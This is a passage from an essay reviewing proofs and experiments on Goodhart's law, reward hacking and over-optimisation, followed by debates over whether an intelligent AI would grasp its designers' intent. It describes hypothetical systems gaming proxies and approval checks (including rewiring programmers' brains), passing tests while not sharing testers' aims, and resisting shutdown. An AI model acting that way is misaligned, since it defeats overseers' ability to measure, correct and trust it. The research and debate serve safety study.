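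Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version of this. If the error is independent of value and its tail is sufficiently heavier, then as the cut-off score t rises,

E[V | U ≥ t] → E[V]

In other words, the average value of the outputs that pass the cut-off falls back to the average of all outputs. The main step in the proof is that a heavy tail is nearly flat far out. If t is a million, an output worth 2 needs almost as large an error to pass as an output worth 0, so the two are almost equally likely to pass. If the errors are independent and their tails are light enough, and value has no upper limit, the average value of the selected outputs instead grows without limit as t rises.

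Selection can help at first and then fail. For example, suppose the values of outputs follow a bell curve and each output's score equals its value, except that a software bug adds 100 points to one output in 1,000, regardless of its value.

| Lowest score accepted | Average value without the bug | Average value with the bug |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.53 | 1.52 |
| 2 | 2.37 | 2.27 |
| 3 | 3.28 | 1.89 |
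| 4 | 4.23 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 5.19 | less than 0.01 |

The bug hardly affects a weak optimiser with a cut-off score of 2, but at a cut-off of 5, almost all the selected outputs are bugged. A bug of fixed size would stop mattering at cut-offs far above 100, but if the errors have a truly heavy tail, larger errors are always possible.

A critic can reject the assumption of a heavy tail, since it is a claim about a particular scoring system and needs evidence. Kwa and colleagues looked for a heavy tail in two openly available reward models, the networks that score a chatbot's answers during training, but the scores of ordinary answers looked light-tailed. Designers can also remove the tail by capping the score, but this may create a new error. For example, financial returns are heavy-tailed, so a trading program with capped rewards would have no incentive to avoid enormous losses.

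### Penalties for straying from a reference policy

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action an agent might take or, for a language model, of each answer it might give. Developers who train a chatbot on a reward model usually penalise it for moving away from a reference policy, which is the model before this training. The penalty is a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies. Developers hope the reward model will be reliable for answers similar to those it learned from.

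Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty can't guarantee good results when scores have a heavy tail. Suppose that under the reference policy the chance of an answer scoring above t is 1/t³. A new policy could copy the reference policy, except that one answer in 100,000 scores above a million. This raises the average score by at least 10, but the divergence is only about 0.0004 bits. A policy can raise the average score as much as it likes by choosing rarer and more extreme answers, while the divergence shrinks towards zero. If value is light-tailed, such a small divergence can barely change its average, however high the average score rises.

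The penalty works much better when errors are light-tailed and independent. As developers relax it, the best policy's average value rises without limit, again assuming that value has no upper bound.

The theorem shows that bad policies with high scores exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues point out that these are only one family of high-scoring policies, and that training might well increase both reward and divergence instead. They also searched for unusual answers that one of the two reward models scored highly. The answers they found were so improbable that giving the best one 1 per cent of the time would add about 19 bits of divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

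### Errors that depend on value

The assumption of independence is easier to dispute. A grader's errors often depend on the output being graded, and Kwa and colleagues accept that real reward models seem to violate the assumption. They give an example in which the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of value, yet selecting for very high scores still fails to produce very high value. Value follows a standard bell curve. Outputs worth between −1 and 1 get an error with a standard deviation of 2, and all other outputs are scored exactly. Very high scores then come almost entirely from the middling outputs, because a large error on one of those is much more likely than an exceptionally valuable output. As the cut-off rises, the average value of the outputs that pass it ends up no higher than 1.

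El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, had separated a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They assumed independent errors. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop that assumption and add a benign form. For value and error that follow bell curves and may be correlated, the average value of outputs scoring above a high cut-off m is approximately

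(a + c) / (a + b + 2c) × m

where a is the variance of value, b the variance of the error and c their covariance, which is positive if they tend to rise together. With a = b = 1 and c = 0, this is the factor of one half from the simple case.

Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case benign because value keeps growing as the cut-off rises, even though the score becomes almost useless for ranking the outputs that pass. In the simple case, the correlation between score and value among those outputs is roughly √2/m, where m is the cut-off, or 0.14 at a cut-off of 10.

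The proof covers cases where value varies more than the error does. Without that condition, the factor can be negative. If a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, it is −0.25, so raising the score lowers value. But a + c is the covariance between score and value, so the two were negatively correlated from the start and the score was never a suitable proxy. For bell curves, then, a proxy that is positively correlated with value stays useful at every level of optimisation.

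Their example of the strong form is more worrying. Value can't be negative, and the lower an output's value, the more likely it is to have an enormous positive error. This could happen if workers who neglect the job have more time to fake the figures. As the cut-off rises, average value falls towards zero, the worst possible level, whereas with independent errors it falls only to the ordinary average. In this example, average value falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, because a large error is then even stronger evidence of low value.

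Majka and El-Mhamdi chose this pattern of errors to make the calculation possible, and real errors may not look like it. Together, the results show that we can't predict what extreme optimisation will do just from how well a proxy correlates with value on average. We also need to know how large the errors can get and which outputs have them.

### Leaving something out

In the models so far, an optimiser picks from a pool of outputs with random errors. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a systematic error, in which the objective leaves out some things people care about. Russell had argued that a system will often push the omitted variables to extremes, and the paper proves that it must do so under certain conditions.

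The model represents the world as a list of attributes, and people want more of each. Limited resources restrict which combinations are possible, because increasing any attribute uses some of them. Each attribute has a lowest possible level. A robot receives a proxy that increases with some of the attributes but ignores at least one, and it keeps raising the proxy until the proxy can go no higher.

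If the robot settles in a final state, every attribute the proxy ignores will be at its lowest level. If one were higher, the robot could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy, which would raise its score, so the state would not be final.

For example, let the true value be √x + √y, the proxy be x alone, and the resource limit be x + y ≤ 10.

| x | y | Proxy | True value |
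|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 3.65 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 3.16 |

At (2, 5), the robot can use the 3 spare units of resources to increase x without touching y, which raises the true value from 3.65 to 4.47. After that, it can increase x only by reducing y. Because of the square roots, each extra unit of x adds less to the true value than the one before, while each further unit taken from y subtracts more. The true value doesn't fall below its starting level until x passes about 9.7, so a designer who checked at any point before then would have concluded that the robot was helping.

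The main theorem goes further and shows that the true value can fall below any given level. The proof considers all the possible states in which people are at least that well off. If this set is bounded and includes its edges, one state in it has the highest proxy score. But the robot can beat that score by taking a little more from an ignored attribute. Since the robot eventually passes every score it can beat, it must eventually leave the set, and the true value then falls below the given level.

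This requires an ignored attribute that can fall low enough. In the example, y can't go below zero, so the true value never drops below 3.16. If the true value were log x + log y, it would fall without limit as y approached zero. Outcomes can therefore be "arbitrarily bad" only when losing enough of one attribute outweighs any gain in the others. That seems true of oxygen, but not of most things a company might leave out of a sales target.

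The easiest assumption to dispute is that the robot can convert everything people care about into more of what the proxy rewards. A chess program such as AlphaZero can't, so the theorem applies better to a system that allocates money, land or attention. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that ranks posts. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the community's well-being, but can easily measure only some of these. In the simulation, optimising any proxy made from just two of the four eventually reduced total value below its starting level.

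A critic can also reject the assumption that the objective is fixed, since real companies change theirs all the time. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that regular updates can help. At each stage, people choose a proxy made of the attributes they currently care about most, relative to the resources each one requires. Each stage leaves people better off if the robot wastes nothing and doesn't change the world much before the next update. The robot must also not prevent people from making further updates.

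### Proxies that never mislead

Perhaps designers could find a simplified objective that is safe to optimise however far a system takes it. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define what this would require. They call a proxy "hackable" if there are two policies, π and π′, such that π′ does better by the proxy but worse by the true reward:

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

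J is a policy's expected total reward. A proxy reward is unhackable if switching to a policy with a higher J under the proxy never lowers J under the true reward.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. If the proxy gives the robot 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms, it is hackable, because cleaning only the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner values more. If the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom, it is not hackable even though it leaves out the kitchen, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another while being worth less to the owner.

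But this safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose it tosses a coin, then cleans the attic on heads and nothing on tails. On average, this earns 0.5 by either measure. Cleaning only the kitchen earns 0 by the proxy but 1 by the owner's standard. The proxy therefore ranks the coin-tossing robot above the kitchen-cleaning one, which is twice as useful to the owner.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions at random), a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy in the same order as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards treats all policies as equal. A proxy that matches the true reward's ranking is hardly a simplification of it, and a reward that treats all policies as equal gives a system nothing to aim for.

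The simplest version of the proof mixes policies. If a proxy is unhackable and neither the proxy nor the true reward treats all policies as equal, then some policy is best by both measures and another is worst by both. A robot could follow the best policy with some probability and the worst one otherwise. As that probability rises from 0 to 100 per cent, both expected rewards rise steadily from their lowest to their highest levels. Every other policy can be compared with these mixtures. If a policy were as good as a 60 per cent mixture by the true reward but as good as a 70 per cent mixture by the proxy, then a 65 per cent mixture would be better than that policy by the true reward and worse by the proxy. The proxy would then be hackable, which contradicts the assumption. The two percentages must therefore match for every policy, so both rewards rank all policies in the same order.

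It doesn't help to consider only policies that do nearly as well as possible on the proxy, or only policies with almost no randomness. But if we allow only a finite set of policies, there is always an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward and still ranks some policies above others.

The weak point is the definition of hackability, which Skalse and colleagues admit is "arguably too strict". A single badly ranked pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if the difference is tiny or no training process would move from one policy to the other. The definition also counts harmless pairs. A dishwashing robot's reward doesn't rank solving climate change above washing dishes, but nobody expects the robot to come across a solution while it learns. Skalse and colleagues say that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". The theorem rules out a perfect guarantee for simplified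 objectives, but doesn't show how often optimising them does harm.

### Proxies that work in ordinary use

Laidlaw and colleagues define a proxy less strictly, as any reward that correlates with the true reward in the situations that arise under a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. They say reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy gets less true reward than the base policy does. Average speed is a proxy for short journeys in this sense. The two correlate when people drive normally, but they stop correlating when cars block the on-ramps, which human drivers hardly ever do.

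They then prove a limit on how much harm optimising the proxy can do:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

Both gains are measured relative to the base policy, in standard deviations of reward under that policy. The correlation between the two rewards is r. χ² measures how differently the new policy spends its time compared with the base policy, and it rises steeply when the new policy often does things that the base policy rarely does. Suppose the proxy gain is 1.6 and r is 0.8. If χ² is 4, the true gain is at least 0.5. If χ² is 9, the lower limit is −0.25, so the theorem no longer guarantees an improvement.

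The formula is a reason to penalise χ² instead of the usual KL divergence. If a situation takes up 0.1 per cent of the base policy's time and 10 per cent of the new policy's, it adds about 10 to χ² but only 0.66 bits to the KL divergence, when both measures compare how the policies spend their time. Comparing only the actions that policies choose can miss large differences in how they spend their time. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a program learned to give slightly less insulin than the base policy because the proxy counted the cost of insulin. These small changes in dose left patients' glucose levels far outside the healthy range.

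In the traffic simulation, the base policy's true score was −2,280, where scores closer to zero mean shorter journeys. Optimising average speed without a penalty lowered the true score to −57,380, while optimising it with the best version of the χ² penalty raised the true score to −1,150. This is good evidence that the method works when designers have a sensible base policy.

The guarantee covers only policies that do nothing beyond what the base policy sometimes does, and it weakens quickly for things the base policy rarely does. So it offers little or no protection for a radically new strategy, such as a good one that no human player would consider. Designers also need to know the proxy's correlation with the true reward, which they can't measure directly if they can't write that reward down.

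### Over-optimisation curves

These theorems describe limits and worst cases, while Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how quickly a proxy wears out. Asking people to judge enough answers would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller proxy models on its preferences. They then optimised a language model's answers against each proxy and tracked the gold score. For reinforcement learning, this formula fitted the results:

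R(d) = d × (α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold score, d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. If α is 2 and β is 1, the gain peaks at about 2.7 when d is about 2.7, and returns to zero when d reaches 7.4. The curve looks much like the ones from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's simulations, although no one had deliberately left anything out of the proxy.

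The simplest tail theorem doesn't explain a rise and fall like this, since reward models seem to have light tails, and light-tailed errors that are independent of value shouldn't cause a fall. Kwa and colleagues think the likely explanation is that the errors depend on value, so that answers with large errors tend to be bad ones. They say more research is needed to find out why.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that the same formula fits methods that train a language model on people's preferences without a separate reward model. The problem therefore doesn't come only from using a separate reward model. They measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the answers. A quadratic curve in d fitted about as well, so the exact formula is less well established than the general shape.

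The 2022 work did not find a clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In their model, the possible answers have independent rewards that follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The system learns about them from M comparisons between pairs, and its policy can diverge from the starting one by at most K. They prove that its average gain is at most

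σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of answers that are relevant to a given question. Once K exceeds the logarithm, straying further can't raise this ceiling, because the data contain too little information about which answers are good. More data helps, but very slowly. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by only 37 per cent.

The test used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and varied the number of comparisons over that same range. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in peak gain, log M explained 99.0 per cent, and M itself explained 57.1 per cent. The test therefore could not distinguish between the first two for that proxy, but the square root fitted the larger proxies better.

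One objection is that a gold model is not a person and may share weaknesses with the proxies trained from it. The theorem also puts an upper bound on gains but doesn't prove that they must fall once K is too large. In the theorem's model, an answer the system has no information about is worth the same on average as one from the starting policy, so choosing blindly wastes effort but does no harm.

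### From wasted effort to catastrophe

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, make the opposite assumption about options the designers know nothing about. In the scenarios they consider, the vast majority of possible outcomes are worth close to nothing, while the present state of the world is worth a good deal. They compare a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network with a superintelligent robot that skilfully maximises an arbitrary score. The first will probably fall over, which is useless but does little harm. The second will rearrange the world to raise its score, and almost none of those arrangements would be good for people.

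One proof shows that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective that depends only on outcomes will cause a catastrophe unless the objective contains an enormous amount of information about what people want. The amount of data limits that information. For example, a million yes-or-no comparisons can supply at most a million bits. In this model, the danger comes from competence, since random or simple behaviour is safe and an agent with the right limits on its capabilities produces good outcomes. One proposal for limiting an optimiser is the quantiliser, which chooses at random among fairly good options.

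*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* comes closest in this literature to proving the argument about unintended means, but its assumptions are also among the strongest. The agent must know its environment well enough to find the best policy for its objective and carry it out. The objective must stay fixed and ignore how the agent gets its results, so the theorem does not cover rules against certain actions. The paper also assumes that nearly all outcomes are worthless, which may be reasonable for an agent that can rearrange the planet, but is much less so for one that can only choose between answers to a question, most of which are harmless even when wrong.

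In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) offer a looser version of the idea that objectives contain too little information. Under their "Proxy Compression Hypothesis", a single score stands for many different qualities, so a valid proof and a fabricated one may get the same mark. A strong optimiser then increasingly produces whichever is easier. The hypothesis plausibly explains many known cases, but it is a framework for classifying them rather than a theorem.

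Most of these results don't distinguish disappointing outcomes from disastrous ones. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, try to do so using two reference points. The first, the baseline value, is what the world would be worth if nobody deployed the agent. A robot that knocks over a vase takes the world below this level without causing a catastrophe, so a second reference point is needed. This is the orthogonal value, which is what the world would be worth if its state had nothing to do with human preferences, as if people had never improved it. The severity of a failure depends on how far it takes the world from the baseline value towards the orthogonal value.

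In the example with √x + √y, the baseline is 3.65 if the world would otherwise stay at (2, 5). If the orthogonal value is 0, the value of a world with none of either attribute, maximising x moves us about 13 per cent of the way from the baseline to 0. The optimiser has driven y to its lowest possible level, as the theorem predicts, but most of the initial value remains. With log x + log y, the same behaviour would be ruinous, even though the proxy, the resources and the optimiser are the same and only the importance of y has changed.

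## Would an intelligent system not understand what its designers meant?

The theorems about imperfect measures assume that an optimiser pursues its score, whatever else it knows. But a machine that could rearrange the world would know a great deal about people, including what they meant by their instructions. Many critics think this defeats the argument about unintended means.

The AI researcher Loosemore (2014) develops this objection in detail in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*. In the title's example, programmers tell a machine to maximise human happiness, and it decides to put everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical linked to pleasure. In Muehlhauser's version, the machine rewires people to be happiest sitting quietly in jars. Loosemore points out that most of us would question the sanity of a person who seriously proposed this, yet Muehlhauser calls the machine superintelligent.

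Bill Hibbard, another AI researcher, had made a similar complaint in 2006. Yudkowsky had imagined an AI that learns to recognise smiling faces and then fills the galaxy with microscopic pictures of them. Hibbard replied that this AI would have to be clever enough to take over the galaxy but unable to tell a tiny drawing from a human face.

Loosemore's objection is about consistency. To stop people from switching it off, the machine would have to understand them well enough not to be outwitted, which means grasping many subtle things. It could also read everything people have written over the centuries about the contradictions in our idea of happiness. Loosemore asks why it would handle every other subtlety brilliantly and fail completely at this one, and thinks that anyone who predicts such a failure has to explain it. The objection can sound like a claim that any machine too stupid to be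 friendly is too stupid to be dangerous, but Loosemore later denied meaning that.

Loosemore also argues that the machine's stubbornness contradicts what it knows about itself. Any real AI would know that its concepts have vague edges, that its probabilities may be wrong and that it has to cut its searches short. So when the programmers protest that the drip is obviously not what they meant, it should suspect that its reasoning has gone wrong. The story works only if the machine replies that it doesn't care. Loosemore calls the underlying assumption the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility", and finds it in the literalness of Muehlhauser and Helm's Golem Genie. In a later discussion, *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, Loosemore reports that Steve Omohundro, who had predicted that AIs would grab resources without regard for anyone's safety, readily agreed that the doctrine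 was implicit in the kinds of AI they were discussing.

One reader suspected that Loosemore was winning by definition, since he could say that any machine that caused a catastrophe was not truly intelligent. Loosemore answered that if someone says a sea slug bit off a swimmer's leg, we can deny it without redefining "sea slug", because we know what sea slugs' mouths are like. The reply is fair as far as it goes, but it means that Loosemore's objection holds only if great intelligence really is incompatible with choosing the dopamine drip.

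### Knowing and caring

In 2013, Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, had answered an earlier article by Loosemore. In Bensinger's story, someone asks a superintelligent genie to fulfil their values, and the result is a disaster. The victim reasons that a superintelligence can't have been too stupid to understand the wish or too weak to grant it, and that nobody built it to hate people, so the disaster can't have happened. The victim overlooks that the genie may have understood the wish perfectly and not cared what they meant by it.

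People often understand a purpose without sharing it. A poker player may know which card an opponent is hoping for and hope for a different one. MIRI's research agenda gives the example of contraception. Learning that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction doesn't make us disapprove of contraceptives.

To illustrate what better understanding would change, suppose, with invented numbers, that the drip raises dopamine by 100 units and ordinary help raises it by 60. The machine estimates that the chance its designers would count the result as happiness is 1 per cent for the drip and 90 per cent for ordinary help.

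| What the goal rewards | Expected score of the drip | Expected score of ordinary help |
|---|---|---|
| Dopamine | 100 | 60 |
| Dopamine, but only if the designers would count the result as happiness | 1 | 54 |

If the goal rewards dopamine alone, the machine chooses the drip, and learning more about its designers won't change that choice because their opinions have no bearing on the goal. Understanding them better does make the machine more reliable if the goal refers to what they would count as happiness, in which case it chooses ordinary help.

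This also answers much of Loosemore's point about fallibility. If a machine whose goal is to raise dopamine doubts its own reasoning, it will check whether the drip raises dopamine, and the programmers' protest is not evidence about that. The protest is evidence of a mistake only if the machine's goal depends on what the programmers meant. A machine without such a goal can accept that it makes errors and still go ahead with the drip.

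Bensinger objects to the proposal that we tell the machine to work out what we meant, once it is clever enough, and adopt that as its goal. Programmers have to build an early version, which Bensinger calls the seed, before any superintelligence exists to advise them. They must give the seed some description of the values it should look for later, and they understand those values imperfectly. If the description is slightly wrong, the mature machine will be able to detect the mistake but will have no reason to correct it.

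Bensinger adds that improving software and understanding human values are different skills. People can already improve software fairly well, but nobody can write down everything that people value. A seed AI could therefore become very good at improving itself before anyone knew how to describe the right goal to it.

### How the goal system would have to be built

Loosemore thought programmers could avoid this by adding "checking code", which compares the machine's plans with what the programmers said they intended. Yudkowsky had called a similar check an extremely good idea, but had warned that a machine told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction with its code might do so by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asked why a machine that must consult the programmers before it acts would rewire their brains before consulting them.

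That is a good answer if every action must pass the check, because brain surgery would have to pass it too. But if the check is one more score to maximise, the answer is worse, because a machine that earns points for each "yes" can raise its score by influencing the people who say it.

In the online argument that followed Bensinger's essay, Loosemore made checking plans against the programmers' description part of the machine's goal. The check would matter as much as anything else in the goal, so the machine would have no reason to look for a way round it. One critic replied that somebody would still have to define what counts as an inconsistency between a plan and a description. If the definition is too strict, the machine will stop whenever it tries anything new, and if it is too loose, the machine will miss some of the cases that matter.

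Another participant said that a machine which proposed the drip had always had some goal other than making people happy, and that this goal had happened to produce the same behaviour until then. Loosemore answered that this changed the story, because in Muehlhauser's version the machine sincerely believes that it is making people happy. Both sides could accept that a machine whose goal really was to do what people meant would not put them on a drip, but they disagreed about how hard it is to build such a machine.

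Loosemore thought the difficulty came from one type of design. The machines in the frightening stories store their goals as explicit statements, reason about them logically and calculate a utility for each outcome, so a single badly defined term can lead to disaster. In the alternative, which Loosemore calls "swarm relaxation", a very large number of simple units adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as possible. The concept of happiness would then be spread over thousands of associations, so a mistake in one of them would matter much less. Loosemore counted the roughly seven billion people alive as examples of this second design, and said there were no examples of the logical design with anything like human intelligence.

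This prediction about technology has held up fairly well, since today's language models are neural networks and nobody writes out their concepts by hand. But the same seven billion examples include fraudsters, who understand what their victims want. The swarm design makes a machine less likely to misunderstand happiness, but doesn't give it a reason to promote happiness. Loosemore also predicted that a badly designed logical machine would notice its own contradictions and turn itself into a swarm, but it would do that only if the change served its existing goals.

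Loosemore also rejects Legg and Hutter's definition, which he considers a trick that lets people call the nanny intelligent when it fails by the ordinary standard of what human minds do. As with Chen's robot that dirties clean laundry, the complaint is about the word "intelligent", not about what the machine would do.

### Do language models refute the older arguments?

Loosemore and Bensinger were arguing about machines that nobody had built. By 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 could give sensible answers to ordinary moral questions, and it usually did what its users meant rather than what they literally said. Matthew Barnett, a writer on AI forecasting, argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that MIRI's researchers should therefore conclude that alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people want) is easier than they had thought.

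Barnett's claim concerns what MIRI called the value identification problem, which is to produce an explicit function that takes any outcome and returns how good it is by human standards. A machine that merely understood our values wouldn't solve this problem, because it might lie about them or say nothing. But anyone can describe an outcome to GPT-4 and ask whether it is good. Barnett thought the answers were approaching an average person's in quality, and that later models would provide an adequate "human value function". He did not claim that MIRI expected AI never to understand human values, or that GPT-4 cares about them. Designers would still have to make a system care about the function.

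In a 2017 talk, the MIRI researcher Nate Soares described the scene from Disney's *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Soares called this fairly realistic for a fictional depiction of AI, and said the trouble was that Mickey's instructions left out other things he cared about. Barnett takes this as a sign that MIRI saw two hard problems, writing down the right objective and making a machine pursue it. He argues that language models have made the first much easier. Bensinger has acknowledged that neither he nor Yudkowsky expected AI to become so good with language so early.

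Yudkowsky replied that it had never seemed hard, since 1996, to get a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of, and that the hard part was shaping its preferences. On this account, the complexity of human values matters because something complicated has to get into the machine's preferences, and the methods for putting anything there are unreliable. Yudkowsky compared better predictions to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which might need bearings but never had them as its main obstacle.

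Yudkowsky made a similar point in a note he added to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* in May 2024. He explained that the story is about how much information a wish has to contain, and hence how much we would have to get a superintelligence to want. It can't be about what an AI would fail to understand, because the device that hurls the mother out of the burning building isn't an AI.

Barnett protested that this answered a claim nobody had made, and that seems right. The story of the broom was about a badly written objective, and MIRI's researchers did present such objectives as a serious difficulty. Language models have reduced that difficulty, since a designer can now say "fill the cauldron" and expect a model to infer that the floor should stay dry. But Yudkowsky is also right that a function that can identify good outcomes doesn't make a machine pursue them.

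Readers debated how useful the function was. One summary of Barnett's position was that designers can now specify human values in a very short program, which calls GPT and asks it what is good. Someone objected that a program that phones a random number and asks whoever answers is just as short, and nobody thinks it helps. The best reply was that a person on the phone is slow and knows nothing about the decision, while a language model could be part of the system that makes the decision and have access to all of its information. This is a real advantage, but it depends on connecting the model's judgements to the system's choices, which was the part in dispute.

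Human values can become easier to specify without becoming more likely to be a system's goal. As a system learns more about the world, every goal becomes easier to specify, because the specification can refer to something the system already represents. Suppose that each extra bit needed to specify a goal halves the chance that training produces it, like the weights in Legg and Hutter's formula. If the intended goal takes 30 bits and an unwanted one takes 20, the unwanted goal is about a thousand times as likely. Better knowledge might reduce these figures to 15 and 5, but the gap would still be 10 bits and the odds would be the same. Nobody knows whether training favours goals in quite this way, so the example shows only that this outcome is possible.

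Barnett's function would be a proxy too. One reader agreed that GPT-4's moral judgement was "pretty good" but thought a good outcome would require something substantially better. The theorems on Goodhart's law give a reason for this worry, since a judge that is reliable about ordinary outcomes can still be unreliable about the strange ones that a powerful optimiser would find. Barnett answers that judgement about as good as a person's should be enough, because Yudkowsky said in his essay that an ordinary human brain contains the missing information.

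Whether GPT-4 cares about human values is harder to settle. Barnett, in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, accepts that it might only predict what a moral person would say. He finds it more plausible that its good behaviour in training carried over to new situations, as we would assume of a person. A transcript of polite and sensible answers could come from either kind of model, so we have to look at what models do when the highest-scoring behaviour is not the intended one.

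### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Philosophers have raised a related objection that doesn't depend on any particular technology. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, examine the following argument:

1. People could realistically build a superintelligent AI, and they would be unable to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, meaning that it could lead to human extinction.

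The premise about goals is Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis". Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. A superintelligence that escapes our control is supposed to surpass people in virtually every domain, which would include reflecting on its goals. Müller and Cannon call this general intelligence. The orthogonality thesis uses what they call instrumental intelligence, which is only skill at reaching whatever goals a system already has, much as in Legg and Hutter's definition. If they are right, the argument is invalid because its main term changes meaning between the premises.

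They then try using the same meaning throughout. If "intelligence" means general intelligence, they doubt the orthogonality thesis. A person brought up to count grains of sand could ask whether this was worth doing and give it up, so a mind far better than ours should be able to do the same. If it means instrumental intelligence, they doubt that the system would escape control. AlphaZero plays chess far better than any person, but it knows nothing about the world beyond the board, and it isn't clear how more skill of that kind would make it dangerous.

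Müller and Cannon give the example of a superintelligent machine whose goal is to win at Go. People who worry about AI expect it to realise that it can't win if someone switches it off, and perhaps that killing everyone would improve its chances, but not that keeping a promise is better than breaking one. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can work out everything else relevant to its situation wouldn't also reach conclusions like that last one.

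The mathematician Olle Häggström replies in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals, but asks what standard it would use to judge them. Suppose a machine whose goal is to make paperclips considers whether to protect ecosystems instead. Its goal is still to make paperclips while it considers this, so it will judge each option by how many paperclips would result, and will usually keep its present goal.

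Häggström describes an exception. A stronger machine whose goal is to protect ecosystems captures the paperclip maximiser and threatens to destroy every paperclip it can find unless the captive adopts the same goal. If the captive agrees, the stronger machine will maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. After reflection, the captive changes its final goal for the sake of paperclips, and from then on it protects ecosystems.

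The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a paperclip maximiser that intelligent couldn't look beyond its narrow goal and see that ecosystems matter more. Häggström answered that a machine which did this would not have been a paperclip maximiser, because its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. His answer is correct, but only by definition. It covers what a machine with a completely fixed final goal would do, and leaves open whether anyone will build one.

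On the question about promises, Häggström distinguishes being able to consider a claim from being able to conclude that it is true. Greater intelligence makes it harder to believe that the moon is made of green cheese, because the claim is false. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", it is also false that keeping a promise is better when the number of wins stays the same, so the machine can understand that claim and reject it.

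That answer depends on "better" having no meaning apart from the machine's own goal. Some philosophers believe there are objective moral truths, which a superintelligence might discover as it would discover facts about physics. Häggström accepts that this leaves part of the question open. Even then, the machine might know these truths without caring about them, unless moral knowledge is motivating in itself.

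Häggström has the stronger case on validity, because a machine with instrumental intelligence across many environments would have the skills the argument needs. AlphaZero seems harmless because it operates in only one environment. Müller and Cannon are right that high intelligence doesn't prevent a system from revising its goals. They dispute only the existential risk, as was clarified when Cannon put the paper up for discussion in *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?* They accept that an instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly.

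Other critics accept that intelligence and goals could vary independently but deny that they will. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects that people defend the modest claim that an intelligent AI could have almost any goal, then reason as if they had shown that a hostile goal was likely. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip story highly unrealistic because it separates intelligence from values completely. In living things, the two evolved together, and what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish.

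The complaint about likelihood is justified, and it applies to anyone who treats the orthogonality thesis as a forecast. The evolutionary argument is less convincing as reassurance. It gives a reason to expect an intelligent system to have some values, shaped by the process that produced it, but a process that rewards high scores needn't produce concern for people.

The argument about unintended means requires only that a system could know what its designers meant and still meet the specified objective in another way. This is a much weaker assumption than the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an intelligent system could have any goal.

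### Would a literal-minded system fail early?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a more practical objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They imagine a robot sent to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it took the instruction literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owners would switch it off and redesign it. Companies usually trust a system with important decisions only after it has done well at less important ones. A machine without common sense would fail those early tests, so nobody would give it important decisions to make.

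This objection is strong against the broom and the Golem Genie, whose failures are immediately obvious, but weaker against Bensinger's genie. A system that understands what its testers want can pass their tests whether or not it shares their aims, so better understanding would make the early tests easier to pass without making the system safer. The objection also depends on the failures being easy to see. If people judge a program only by an automatic score, a shortcut that raises the score may look like good work.

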